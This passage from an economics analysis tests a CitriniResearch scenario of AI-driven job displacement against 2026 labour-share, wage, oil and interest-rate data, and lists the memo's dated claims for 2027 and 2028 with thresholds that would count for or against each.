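In the memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). At that level, 2026 would be the first year in which the share was below half since records began in 1929.

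The two figures almost certainly come from different measures, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nearly two-thirds of the memo's ten-point fall had already happened. Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production, and in principle it equals GDP. Statisticians can count labour income in several ways. For example, some measures treat part of a self-employed plumber's earnings as payment for labour, even though those earnings aren't an employee's pay.

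Suppose an economy has $100 of income, of which employees receive $50 and self-employed people earn $6 for their work. Labour's share is 50% on the narrow measure, which counts only employees, and 56% on the broad one, which includes the self-employed. Nobody has lost any income. Measures that cover only businesses give different results because they leave out government workers.

The record low fits the memo's claim that workers are getting a smaller share, but the share had been falling for decades before coding agents existed. To test the memo, a reader would need to follow the measure that stood at 56% in 2024. A fall of one or two points by the end of 2027 would continue the old trend, or speed it up somewhat, while a fall of five points would be extraordinary.

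### The war and oil shock that the memo left out

CitriniResearch's scenario didn't include a war in the Middle East, a jump in oil prices or a return of inflation. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was about $95 a barrel in early December. Oil prices rose nearly 5% on December 1 after new attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

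The war, which a scenario about AI could not fairly be expected to predict, makes it harder to interpret the claims that came true. Average hourly pay was $38.10 in November, about 26 cents less than workers needed to keep up with prices over the year. In the memo, real wages fall because AI weakens workers' bargaining power, but expensive energy explains at least part of the actual fall. If prices had risen by 2%, the same pay increase would have raised real wages by about 1%.

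Interest rates have also moved the opposite way from the memo's scenario, in which investors expect consumers to spend less and buy government bonds, pushing the ten-year yield down to 3.2% by about February 2027. The yield would have to fall by almost two percentage points in three months to reach that level. Higher rates could also bring down AI shares even if the companies' prospects hadn't changed.

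The war also helped set off this year's withdrawals from private-credit funds, which the memo's account of locked-up capital doesn't anticipate. Inflation could make the memo's later chapters somewhat more plausible by delaying interest-rate cuts.

### What is due in 2027 and 2028

The next table lists the scenario's main claims whose dates haven't yet passed. CitriniResearch didn't say what evidence would count for or against them, so the thresholds in the last two columns are only rough guides.

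| Due | Claim in the memo | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Ten-year yield falls to 3.2% | Below 4%, with weak hiring | Still near 5% |
| March 2027 | Median American uses 400,000 tokens a day; commissions for home buyers' agents fall below 1% in large cities | AI agents make many everyday purchases | People still do most of their own shopping, and commissions stay near 2.5% |
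| April 2027 | Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software debt; Mastercard's purchase growth slows to 3.4% | Downgrades that cite AI; shoppers switch away from cards | Few downgrades; card use grows with total spending |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Recession, after two quarters of falling output | Output falls while AI revenue grows fast | Output keeps growing |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000; software companies default | Claims above 400,000, mostly from office workers | Claims below 300,000; few defaults |
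| November 2027 | Regulators tighten insurers' capital rules; markets crash | Losses on software loans force insurers to sell assets | Insurers absorb their losses without large sales |
| Early 2028 | Federal revenue is 12% below projections | Wage taxes fall while company profits rise | Revenue is close to projections |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%; the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak; labour's share is 46% | Unemployment above 8%, after office jobs fell first | Unemployment below 6% |

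Some of these readings would be ambiguous on their own. A recession in 2027 would match the memo's date, but expensive oil and high interest rates could cause one regardless of AI. Software defaults would also be ambiguous, since a company that borrowed when rates were low may struggle to refinance at today's rates even if its customers are loyal. The table therefore combines readings, such as falling output together with fast-growing AI revenue.

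The memo's timetable already looks very hard to meet. Unemployment would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month from November 2026 to reach 10.2% by June 2028, adding more than 500,000 unemployed people a month. Employment can fall that quickly in a severe recession, but the economy was still growing strongly in the third quarter of 2026.

The memo's claims about house prices come last and will take the longest to test. A fall like its 11% in San Francisco would support the scenario only if highly paid residents had lost income first, because high mortgage rates can also push prices down. Stable prices in 2027 wouldn't refute the scenario, since the memo's households spend their savings before they miss a payment.

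### Why an accurate opening doesn't confirm the ending

Several rival scenarios begin with the same boom. In both Schroders scenarios, it runs until investors begin to have doubts late in 2026, and Dario Perkins of TS Lombard expects it to last until early 2028. Heavy spending in 2026 is expected under all of these scenarios, so it can't show which is right.

As an example with invented probabilities, an investor might give the memo's sequence a 10% chance. The investor might also think job openings in October had a 20% chance of exceeding 7 million if the memo was on schedule and an 80% chance if it wasn't. There were 7.74 million openings, which should reduce the investor's estimate for the sequence to about 3%. The example shows why one wrong claim about jobs can matter more than several correct ones about the boom.

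The fall in share prices since October is a little more informative, and it fits Schroders' timing better than CitriniResearch's. In CitriniResearch's memo, shares move sideways at the end of 2026 because good news about AI suppliers offsets bad news about the economy. In reality, AI shares led the fall while the economy did well. 24/7 Wall St. reported that technology shares lost 3.8% on December 4 while health-care shares gained 1.6%. This suggests that investors doubted AI valuations rather than consumers' incomes, though Nvidia's trouble with Congress that week may also have contributed.

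Job openings have been rising, whereas they fall in the memo, so it is hard to defend the memo as early rather than wrong. That defence works better for the broader idea of displacement, which doesn't depend on CitriniResearch's dates. Coding agents might take until 2029 to affect as many jobs as they do in the memo by 2027, and in the meantime the labour data could look much as they do now.

The BLS will publish its jobs figures for June 2027 on July 2. In the memo, the economy is in recession by then, and unemployment claims surge weeks later. If unemployment is still close to 4%, CitriniResearch's timetable will have been wrong, but workers could still be displaced more slowly.
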